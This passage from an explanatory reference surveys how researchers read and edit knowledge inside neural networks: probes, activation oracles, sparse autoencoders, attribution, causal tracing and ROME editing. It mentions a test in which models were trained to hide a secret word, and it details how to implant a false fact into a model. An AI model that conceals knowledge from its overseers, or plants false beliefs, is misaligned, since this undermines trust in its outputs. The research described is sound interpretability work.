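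Using this kind of hidden knowledge improved accuracy only a little in practice. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Sampling 1,000 answers per question and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to samples that lacked it, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### Facts that questions cannot reach

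A model can also store a fact that doesn't show up in its activations when somebody asks about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them (trained them further) on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the models had also read.

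When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, accuracy was close to zero, even though the models could reproduce the biographies. Bigger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings didn't fix this. Accuracy improved greatly when the training text included several differently worded biographies of each person, or the same sentences in a different order.

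One of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, studied Communications. If her biography has only one fixed wording, "Communications" always follows the same sentences about her birthday, home town and university. A model can learn to predict the word from all of that text without connecting it to her name alone, but a question gives only her name. Probes supported this explanation. After training on varied text, a nearly linear probe could read a person's details from the activations at their name. Without that variety, the information was spread across the other words of the biography.

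Gekhman and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the activations held signs of the right answer that the output did not reflect. In Forger's case, the fact is in the weights, but the question doesn't bring it into the activations in a form that a simple probe can read, so probing would fail too. Prompting with the original text might work, since a model that cannot answer "What did she study?" may still complete the sentence it saw in training. This is worth trying before claiming that a model lacks a fact.

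Changing the main training works better than trying to repair the model afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from the start on biographies mixed with questions about half of the people, and it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Rewording some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies stayed the same.

These experiments used small models and artificial biographies. Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings, so the problem probably matters most for facts that appear in only one or two documents, which include a lot of specialist knowledge.

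### Bits per parameter

Researchers have also tried to measure how much a model can store in total. They usually measure this in bits. One bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. Birth dates in the invented biographies had 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits.

A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each weight is rounded to 8 bits. At that rate, a birth date takes about eight parameters to store. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

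Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns, so the models could learn it only by memorising it. They increased the amount of data until the amount memorised levelled off. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and much smaller models, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the 3.6-bit estimate as a refinement of the 2-bit one, but the two estimates are for different kinds of material. The capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model would be 5.5, 14 or 25 billion bits, extrapolating from 0.78, 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter respectively.

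None of these numbers measures expertise. The tide formula for the imaginary harbour has only three constants, so it might take a hundred bits to write down, and it works for dates nobody has measured. A list of 100,000 random birth dates takes 1.6 million bits and predicts nothing beyond the list. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until their capacity was full, then began to generalise and memorised less. A model can therefore become more skilled while the number of bits it has memorised falls. Some of the stored bits may also be useless to anybody asking questions, as Forger's biography shows.

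### Turning activations into text

A probe tests for one property that a researcher chose in advance. Several newer tools let researchers ask open-ended questions about activations and get answers in words. Most use a second language model, the *reader*, which is often a copy of the model under study.

Patchscopes, from 2024, needs no training when the reader is a copy of the original model. A researcher runs the original model on some text, takes the activation at one token, and inserts it into the reader while the reader processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". LatentQA, from later that year, trains the reader on questions and answers about activations and usually gives it activations from many tokens.

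The reader model's answer might come from something the original model worked out, but the reader might also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, or answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested for each of these in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025).

A text-only baseline gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, but no activations. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3, the baseline averaged 64% accuracy, the same as LatentQA, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the baseline averaged 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%. Because a model can do this well without activations, the benchmark cannot show that a tool reads them.

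Next, they trained a separate model to rebuild the input from the activations and had a model answer from the rebuilt text. This method got 82% of the currency questions right, against 79% for LatentQA. LatentQA did slightly better on athletes' sports and positions, but rebuilding the text was enough to explain most of its performance. Finally, they gave the reader knowledge that the original model lacked. The reader often answered from its own knowledge, which would mislead anyone trying to find out what the original model knew.

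A convincing test therefore needs information that is missing from both the input text and the reader. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, created it by fine-tuning. An activation oracle is a LatentQA reader with broader training, here about a million examples. Some ask about a model's instructions, some are yes/no questions about a text, and others ask for the words just before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, the researchers change the oracle's own activation h at that position to

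h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the activation under study and ‖·‖ means length. This gives v the same length as h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

They then fine-tuned copies of the original models on biographies of 100 invented people, whom the oracles had never seen, with favourite foods, sports, board games and so on. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model on "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about that person. The oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. These answers couldn't have come from the input, and the improvement over untrained readers suggests that the oracles were reading something from the activations. But the simplest baseline, asking the fine-tuned models directly, gave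 over 80%, so it recovered these facts far better than the oracles did.

The evidence for oracles is stronger when a model withholds an answer. In one test, researchers trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used the models' internals. In two of three such tests, the oracle matched or beat the best text-only method, which was simply to have the model continue a line beginning "The secret is".

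Oracles also give confident guesses when they lack the answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word test, with a different set-up, this filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% on the answers it kept, but it kept answers for only 19.4% of the items. About 18% of all items ended up with a correct answer, so the filter discarded more than half of the correct answers. Agreement also doesn't show where an answer came from, because an oracle that always gives the same answer from its own knowledge would pass the filter.

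Bauer and colleagues also changed the oracle's training questions to make guessing from the text harder. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked the oracle about the later part, giving it activations only from the earlier part. Together with several other changes, this made answers more specific and reduced fabrication. They report that the oracle still fabricates often, and they note that in many settings a person can learn the same thing by reading the model's reasoning.

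In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a tool that needs no reader, the *Jacobian lens*. A small change to an activation alters what the model is likely to write later. The researchers measured this effect at each layer and averaged it over 1,000 prompts, which gave one matrix J per layer. The lens multiplies an activation h by J and then applies the model's usual last step:

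lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the result, W converts it into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Because the matrix is fixed, the method involves no second model whose guesses could affect the list.

The words shown by the lens could still be irrelevant to what the model is doing, so the researchers tested them by changing the model's activations. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in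 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers defined these components by their effect on later words, so changing them was certain to affect the output in some way. The more informative result is that changing the animal changed the number of legs. The spider component might already have contained a bit of "8", but swaps of the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to produce the answer. That is evidence of use, in this reference's sense, which neither the hidden-knowledge study nor the oracle tests provide.

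### Facts and skill

Most of these measurements concern isolated facts such as spouses, birthdays and favourite foods. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also places Paris in France. Expertise includes knowing what to check first and when a rule doesn't apply, which is hard to test with a list of right and wrong answers. Their method could be extended to some skills, but few fields have a way of judging answers as reliable as a chess engine. In chess, a researcher could replace the answers with moves, use a strong engine to determine which move in each pair is better, and compare a probe's ranking with the model's own.

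The Jacobian lens gives direct evidence that tools for reading words out of a model's activations can miss a skill. The part of the activations that the lens can translate into words never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. In one experiment, Claude continued a passage with lines of roughly fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any lens component for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

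When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed its answer to 65. The model had been using the length all along, but the length became readable only when the researchers asked for it, and they already knew what to ask about.

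## Finding signals nobody thought to look for

A researcher can look for properties that nobody has named, which probes cannot do. One way is to split a network's activations into parts without labels, work out which parts affect the prediction, and only then ask what those parts represent. The usual tool for splitting activations is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites them as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned dictionary.

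### How a sparse autoencoder works

Inspecting activations one at a time rarely works, because a single activation often contributes to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which is that a network represents more concepts than a layer has activations by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few concepts are present in any one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions.

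Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For a list of activations x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f contains one number per feature, which is the strength of that feature in this input. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the b terms are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

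L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero.

Suppose that a layer has only two activations, x = (3, 4), and that the dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could write x as 3A + 4B or as 5C. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for 3A + 4B and 5λ for 5C, so training favours the single feature. If many inputs lie along C, the SAE will tend to learn C as a feature, although nobody has told it what C stands for. (The directions need a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.)

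Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features instead of using the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so inputs use k features on average but a complicated one can use more. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) used BatchTopK in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, with 256 activations, 1,024 features and k = 16. Their model, PolarBERT, estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice. They checked that the SAE had kept the information the model uses by feeding x̂ to the model in place of x. This moved the predicted direction by 0.65° on average, whereas replacing x with the average activations moved it by 56°.

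A common failure is that many features hardly ever activate. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on a model of microscope images and found that 7,640 of its 8,192 features were effectively dead. Their algorithm, which repeatedly picks the features that best match what remains unexplained, left only 55 dead. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had 286 dead features until they added a loss term that trains idle features to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

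A trained SAE gives a researcher numbered, unlabeled features. To label one, she collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share, or compares its activation with measured quantities. With a thousand features, some will match almost any label by chance. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore picked candidate labels on one set of events and tested them on another. They repeated the test on events matched for brightness, number of light pulses and direction, to rule out features that only track something correlated with their labels. Most of their 1,024 features matched none of the concepts they tested.

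### Which features drive a prediction

Most features have little to do with any particular prediction. *Attribution* estimates how much each one contributes. If y is the model's output, a common estimate for feature j is

aⱼ = fⱼ · ∂y/∂fⱼ

The gradient ∂y/∂fⱼ is the rate at which y changes as the feature gets stronger. If the feature has strength 2 and the rate is 0.3, removing it should lower y by about 0.6. This estimate would be exact if y changed linearly with the feature's strength, which it usually doesn't. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every feature, while removing features individually takes one run each. It makes sense to rank features by attribution, then remove the top few and measure how much y changes.

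Averaging gradients over many inputs can also mislead. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found one direction in PolarBERT's activations that accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity across a set of test events, but 0% of the sensitivity for the median event. A minority of highly sensitive events produced almost all of the total.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes one such search from start to finish. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, with 147 letters around the core, or 167 including the adjacent linker. Fragment lengths partly reflect this packing. DNA also carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help regulate genes and differ between cell types. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation,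 so Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal.

The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and its methylation. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. Goodfire examined the result in four steps.

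1. It trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. They recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but did less well on where in the genome it came from.
2. It trained a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
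3. It projected the activations into three dimensions, where fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. The bending of the curve seemed to single out certain lengths, including 167 letters. This is weak support, because the write-up describes 167 as a minimum of curvature in one place and a peak in another.
4. It built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone. Seven measures, such as the median length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 genome regions gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidates. Goodfire resampled the training group 100 times, kept the 11 candidates that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

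With so many candidates and only 81 people, some measurements will separate patients from controls by luck. Resampling removes the unstable ones, but a coincidence among those 81 people will turn up in most resamples. The more important test is therefore on people outside the original group, and Goodfire used 25 from another cohort, OPTIMA. For comparison, Goodfire also put methylation and the estimated mix of cell types through the same selection procedure.

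| Measurements in the classifier | AUROC on the 25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell-type mix | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell-type mix | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient above a random control. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. If the 25 people were 13 patients and 12 controls, they would form 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off score, it doesn't measure how many healthy people a real test would wrongly flag.

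The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two classifiers perform equally well. The difference between the two results, 0.23, is more informative. If the results are treated as independent, a rough calculation from the interval widths gives this difference a standard error of about 0.16 and a 95% interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. A proper test would compare the classifiers on the same people, which might narrow the interval. Fragment length probably carries some signal, but 25 people are too few to establish that it beats methylation.

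The simple classifier also provides only limited evidence about Pleiades, because Goodfire fitted it to people's diagnoses rather than to Pleiades' outputs. It therefore tests whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's disease, not whether Goodfire extracted the model's own rule. Goodfire got the idea of looking at fragment length from the network. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths to detect tumours, and Goodfire drew on their work when it chose its seven measures. But according to Goodfire, nobody had applied the idea systematically to Alzheimer's disease.

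Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might also predict the diagnosis for reasons unrelated to the disease. For example, if patients' samples had waited longer in the laboratory than controls' samples, a difference in handling could look like a difference in biology. This risk is lower because Goodfire replaced each measurement with its rank among the regions in that person's sample, and a uniform shortening of fragments would not change the ranks. The separate cohort also helps, because an artefact would have to occur in both cohorts to produce a misleading test result.

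On a Parkinson's dataset, the final classifier scored 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62). Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's disease, but a classifier can also fail because a new laboratory prepares its samples differently. The evidence would be more convincing if the same dataset had included Alzheimer's patients and the classifier had detected them.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente also won $1 million in March 2026 for a separate Alzheimer's research platform, according to AD Data Initiative's *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026). Goodfire wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results seem to have appeared by early October 2026. Until they do, fragment length is a promising candidate marker for Alzheimer's disease.

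### From attribution to a theorem

Attribution works without an SAE when a network's inputs already have names. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used it to study knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. An *invariant* is a quantity that stays the same when the loop is reshaped without being cut. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the *signature*, a whole number written σ. Others describe the curved geometry of the space around the knot. The researchers suspected the two kinds were connected but did not know how.

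They trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots in a test set, against a baseline of 25%, so some connection probably existed. They then scored each input by

rᵢ = average over knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's error and xᵢ is the input. Three inputs stood out, and a new network that received only those three did equally well. All three describe a tube around the knot. The number λ is the length of a path along the tube, called the longitude. The other two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, which describes a loop around the tube, called the meridian.

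The mathematicians then found a way to combine them, which they called the *natural slope*:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

If you leave the meridian at a right angle and walk along the tube until you meet the meridian again, you will have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the slope. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51i, which gives a slope of about −18.6. Its signature is −8, and twice that is −16. A straight-line model that used only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope alone predicted the signature as well as the network did.

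The researchers conjectured that the gap between 2σ and the slope is never more than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets supported this, the biggest containing about 1.7 million knots. They then constructed unusual knots from repeatedly twisted braids in order to break the conjecture, and succeeded. To repair it, they added the *injectivity radius*, a measure of how tight the space around the knot gets, which had also scored highly in the attribution. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved that for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot K (the large class of knots with this kind of geometry),

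|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

A good fit doesn't guarantee that a statement is true. In this case, more than a million examples fit a false statement because the exceptions are rare among ordinary knots. The mathematicians could build exceptions deliberately and then settle the question with a proof. Researchers can do neither for a marker of Alzheimer's disease, so they can only test more people.

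Researchers disagree about how much the network contributed. Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that its role in the knot result was small and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. In his view, deep learning mainly marks many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. The success of the straight-line model partly supports him, but that model needed the slope, which nobody had defined until attribution narrowed the list of inputs. Davis may still be right that a simpler method would have picked out the same three inputs. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that the network plays no part in justifying the theorem. Mathematicians can check the proof without understanding or trusting the network.

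Davis gives deep learning more credit for the team's other result, about polynomials that mathematicians calculate from large directed graphs. The network learned to predict the polynomials, and attribution picked out the most relevant part of each graph. One type of edge appeared there more often than expected, even though the network's input didn't include edge types. The team followed this up, found a new way to split the graphs, and proved a formula for the polynomials. They also conjectured that every split of this kind gives the right polynomial, and found no exceptions in about 3 million cases, but their knot result is a reason to be cautious about that conjecture.

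### Rediscovery and discovery

Most other searches of scientific models have found what scientists already knew. This is sometimes deliberate, because a method is easy to score when the answers are known. Beattie and colleagues designed their experiments this way and claim no new biology.

One of their tests used *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved almost identical wings. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from an image model for about 24,800 photographs. They then ranked the features by how well each separated two lookalike subspecies:

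s = 2 · |AUROC − 0.5|

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. In all three pairs tested, the top feature matched a trait that experts already use to tell the butterflies apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. Between 60% and 100% of the top five features did so, depending on the pair. A co-author who knows these butterflies judged the matches, so some may have been too generous. The specimen labelled *H. melpomene* that most strongly activated one feature turned out to be an *H. erato*.

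In photographs of fish, SAE features corresponded to heads, eyes and dorsal fins without any labels for body parts. Parts that took up more of the images were easier to recover, and rare ones were much harder. This is a problem for discovery because an overlooked trait is likely to be small or uncommon.

Donhauser and colleagues faced a related problem with cells. Training rewards an SAE mostly for reconstructing whatever varies most, which in microscope images is often ordinary variation, such as the stage of a cell's growth cycle. They therefore measured how untreated cells vary and rescaled the activations to reduce that variation before looking for features. They compared the results with 964 measurements hand-designed by experts. The learned features were almost as selective for particular genetic changes, and the two sets tended to do well on the same changes, with a correlation of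 0.71. So the method mostly found patterns like those the experts' measurements already captured. Some features also tracked the batch in which an experiment was run, which shows that a search without labels can pick up laboratory artefacts as well as biology.

Work on proteins has had similar results. InterPLM and related projects applied SAEs to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reports that the features they found match well-established concepts, including binding sites and structural motifs.

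The neutrino study also recovered familiar quantities, but it newly found that the model encoded information that the part predicting direction barely used. One feature was active for bright events with little noise and separated them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 on matched events. Removing this feature increased the error in the predicted direction by 0.034°, about the same as removing unrelated features (0.024°).

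Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error. Removing the same feature now raised the predicted error by roughly a third, so whether a model uses a feature can depend on which output is examined. The new output was also useful for selecting events. Keeping the 20% with the lowest predicted error cut the median error from 51.3° to 3.2°, while keeping the brightest 20% cut it only to 20.2°. Physicists would expect bright, clean events to be easier to reconstruct, and the researchers describe this result as a positive control.

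### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

For a concept that already has a label, a linear probe is usually a better choice than an SAE. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAE features underperformed probes on labelled concepts, and their own results are consistent with it. A probe distinguished events with large and small direction errors with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed their tests for this. A linear regression on all the activations selected events about as well as the small network, with a median error of 3.16° against 3.15°. The SAE may have led them to try predicting the error, but the prediction didn't require it.

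Other methods that don't use labels are a fairer comparison. Beattie and colleagues compared an SAE with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and two other methods. They measured how well the best-matching feature identified each of many kinds of object in photographs. The SAE's mean average precision was 0.224, compared with 0.093 for PCA, 0.088 for semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation and 0.031 for k-means clustering. A better SAE design reached 0.389.

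This is good evidence for SAEs, although the comparison was uneven. The best match could come from any of 16,384 SAE features but only 256 PCA components. The number of features can't fully explain the SAE's better result, because k-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst. On a different measure, the purity of each feature's 16 strongest image patches, k-means beat the standard SAE by 0.795 to 0.748. In the neutrino model, PCA found much the same pattern of brightness and noise as the SAE, but in a single component, whereas the SAE had separate features for clean and noisy events.

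SAEs also learn somewhat different features each time they are trained. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four from different random starting weights. A version of the bright, clean feature appeared in all four and passed validation in three, but the main feature for noisy events passed in only one. Anyone using an SAE to choose an expensive experiment should train several and prioritize features that recur.

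### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner and colleagues object that interpretability "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A network can predict well without representing the process that produced its data, and then no extraction method will find that process inside it. In their clearest example, Vafa and colleagues trained models that predicted planetary orbits accurately but had not learned Newton's laws. In models of gene activity, researchers found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Posner and colleagues conclude that explanations have to be built in during training, and propose a design for doing so.

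Their examples show that some good predictors lack the underlying mechanism, but not that all of them do. The small network that learned modular addition, for example, had found a genuine method. However, a researcher usually can't tell in advance which kind of model she has, and better extraction tools won't reveal that a rule is false.

The objection matters most for claims about mechanism. A blood test for Alzheimer's disease can be useful without explaining the disease, as long as it works on new patients in new hospitals. Fragment length could meet that standard even if nobody ever finds out why it changes. Saying that Pleiades has revealed how the disease works would be a much bigger claim, and Goodfire doesn't make it.

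Goodfire answers this kind of objection by describing interpretability as "hypothesis triage". Biologists can measure far more things than they can follow up, and a trained model gives them a reason to test some before others. The evidence for each suggestion then comes from the experiment that tests it, so a wrong suggestion wastes one experiment. The knot result fits this description, since the network helped narrow the search and a proof then established the result.

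This reply is reasonable, but ranking hypotheses helps only if the model's suggestions succeed more often than the ones researchers would have tried anyway, and none of these studies measured that. A laboratory could test it by mixing ten suggestions from a model with ten from specialists who haven't seen the model's list, then running all twenty experiments without telling the experimenters which list each came from.

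## Editing a model to test where its knowledge lies

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so to test for use a researcher has to change the information and see whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose that h is a list of activations and d is a direction of length 1 that stands for a concept. Removing the direction gives

h′ = h − (h · d)d

and leaves the rest of h alone. If d carries the moon's phase in the harbour network, the predicted tidal range should stop varying with the moon. Adding the direction, or *steering*, gives

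h′ = h + αd

where α sets the strength. As *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) notes, α can suppress a concept as well as amplify it. Researchers also use *patching*, which means copying an activation from one run into another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the example of taking it from a clean run and putting it into a corrupted one.

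These changes last for a single run. A researcher can also change the weights, replacing a matrix W with W + Δ, which affects every later run.

A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output, so a steering experiment should include random directions of the same length for comparison. The neutrino study did something similar by removing unrelated features. Removing a feature may change nothing even if the network uses it, because the network may keep the same information in another place.

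### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find which activations matter when a language model recalls a fact. Their models were transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of activations for every token, and in each layer an *attention* part and an MLP both add to that list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP works on one token at a time.

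Their method, *causal tracing*, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every activation. The model should give "Seattle" a high probability.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" should collapse.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the activation saved from the clean run. Then let the model finish normally.

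The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, noisy)

and repeating the last step for every token and layer produces a map. For a similar prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noisy run. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, the effect would be 0.399.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name (the end of "Needle") recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention's. Restoring activations just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected.

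Meng and colleagues then restored the early activations while holding the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. The lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that information from those layers must pass through the middle MLPs to produce an answer. They proposed that these MLPs take in a subject and output remembered properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

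### The ROME edit, step by step

Causal tracing examines activations, but the proposal also concerns where the weights store facts. To test that part, Meng and colleagues developed *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), which changes one fact by modifying a single weight matrix.

An MLP in a transformer contains two matrices. ROME treats the second, W, as a memory that maps *keys* to *values*. A key k is the list of numbers that reaches W when the model processes a subject such as the Space Needle. The MLP then adds the value v = Wk, which may include the subject's location, to the running activations. The MLP uses the same W for every subject, so changing the value for one key usually changes the values for others.

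To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME does the following:

1. Find the key k\*. Put the name after 50 short random openings, run the model on each, and average the numbers that reach W at the name's last token.
2. Find the value v\*. Search by gradient descent for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
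3. Replace W with a matrix Ŵ that maps k\* to v\* and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys sampled from Wikipedia text, so C reflects which keys are common. Multiplying by C⁻¹ directs the change away from the common keys.

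A matrix with two inputs and two outputs is enough to see the formula work. Suppose that the first output pushes the model towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". With semicolons separating the rows of a matrix, let

W = [1, 1; 0, 0], k\* = (1, 1), v\* = (0, 2)

At present Wk\* = (2, 0), which means Seattle, and the gap is (−2, 2). In the sample text, the key (1, 0) occurred once and the key (0, 1) four times, so C = [1, 0; 0, 4]. Then

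C⁻¹k\* = (1, 0.25)

(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25

Λ = (−2, 2) / 1.25 = (−1.6, 1.6)

Ŵ = W + [−1.6, −0.4; 1.6, 0.4] = [−0.6, 0.6; 1.6, 0.4]

The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (0, 2), so the stored location of the Space Needle is now Paris. The change to the matrix is called "rank-one" because both of its rows are multiples of the same vector, (1, 0.25).

Suppose the other two keys belong to other Seattle landmarks, and both had the value (1, 0) before the edit. The common key (0, 1) now gives (0.6, 0.4), which is still closer to Seattle than to Paris. The rare key (1, 0) gives (−0.6, 1.6), so the edit has accidentally placed that landmark in Paris. If ROME had treated all keys as equally common, it would have placed both landmarks in Paris. The formula preserves the values of common keys by letting those of rare keys change more, which may be a problem for specialist knowledge. Real keys have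 thousands of entries and overlap less than these.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. The table gives results for 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show the share of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The last column shows the share in which the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

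| Model | Edited prompt (%) | Reworded prompt (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| After fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| After ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician" and, in another continuation, that he invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The model made up the vaccine claim, so an edited model's elaborations are not evidence of anything it had learned.

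The group behind ROME, which changes one fact at a time, designed MEMIT to change many at once. For a single fact, MEMIT differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers, according to Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For a batch, it works out the change each fact needs separately, then combines the changes.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

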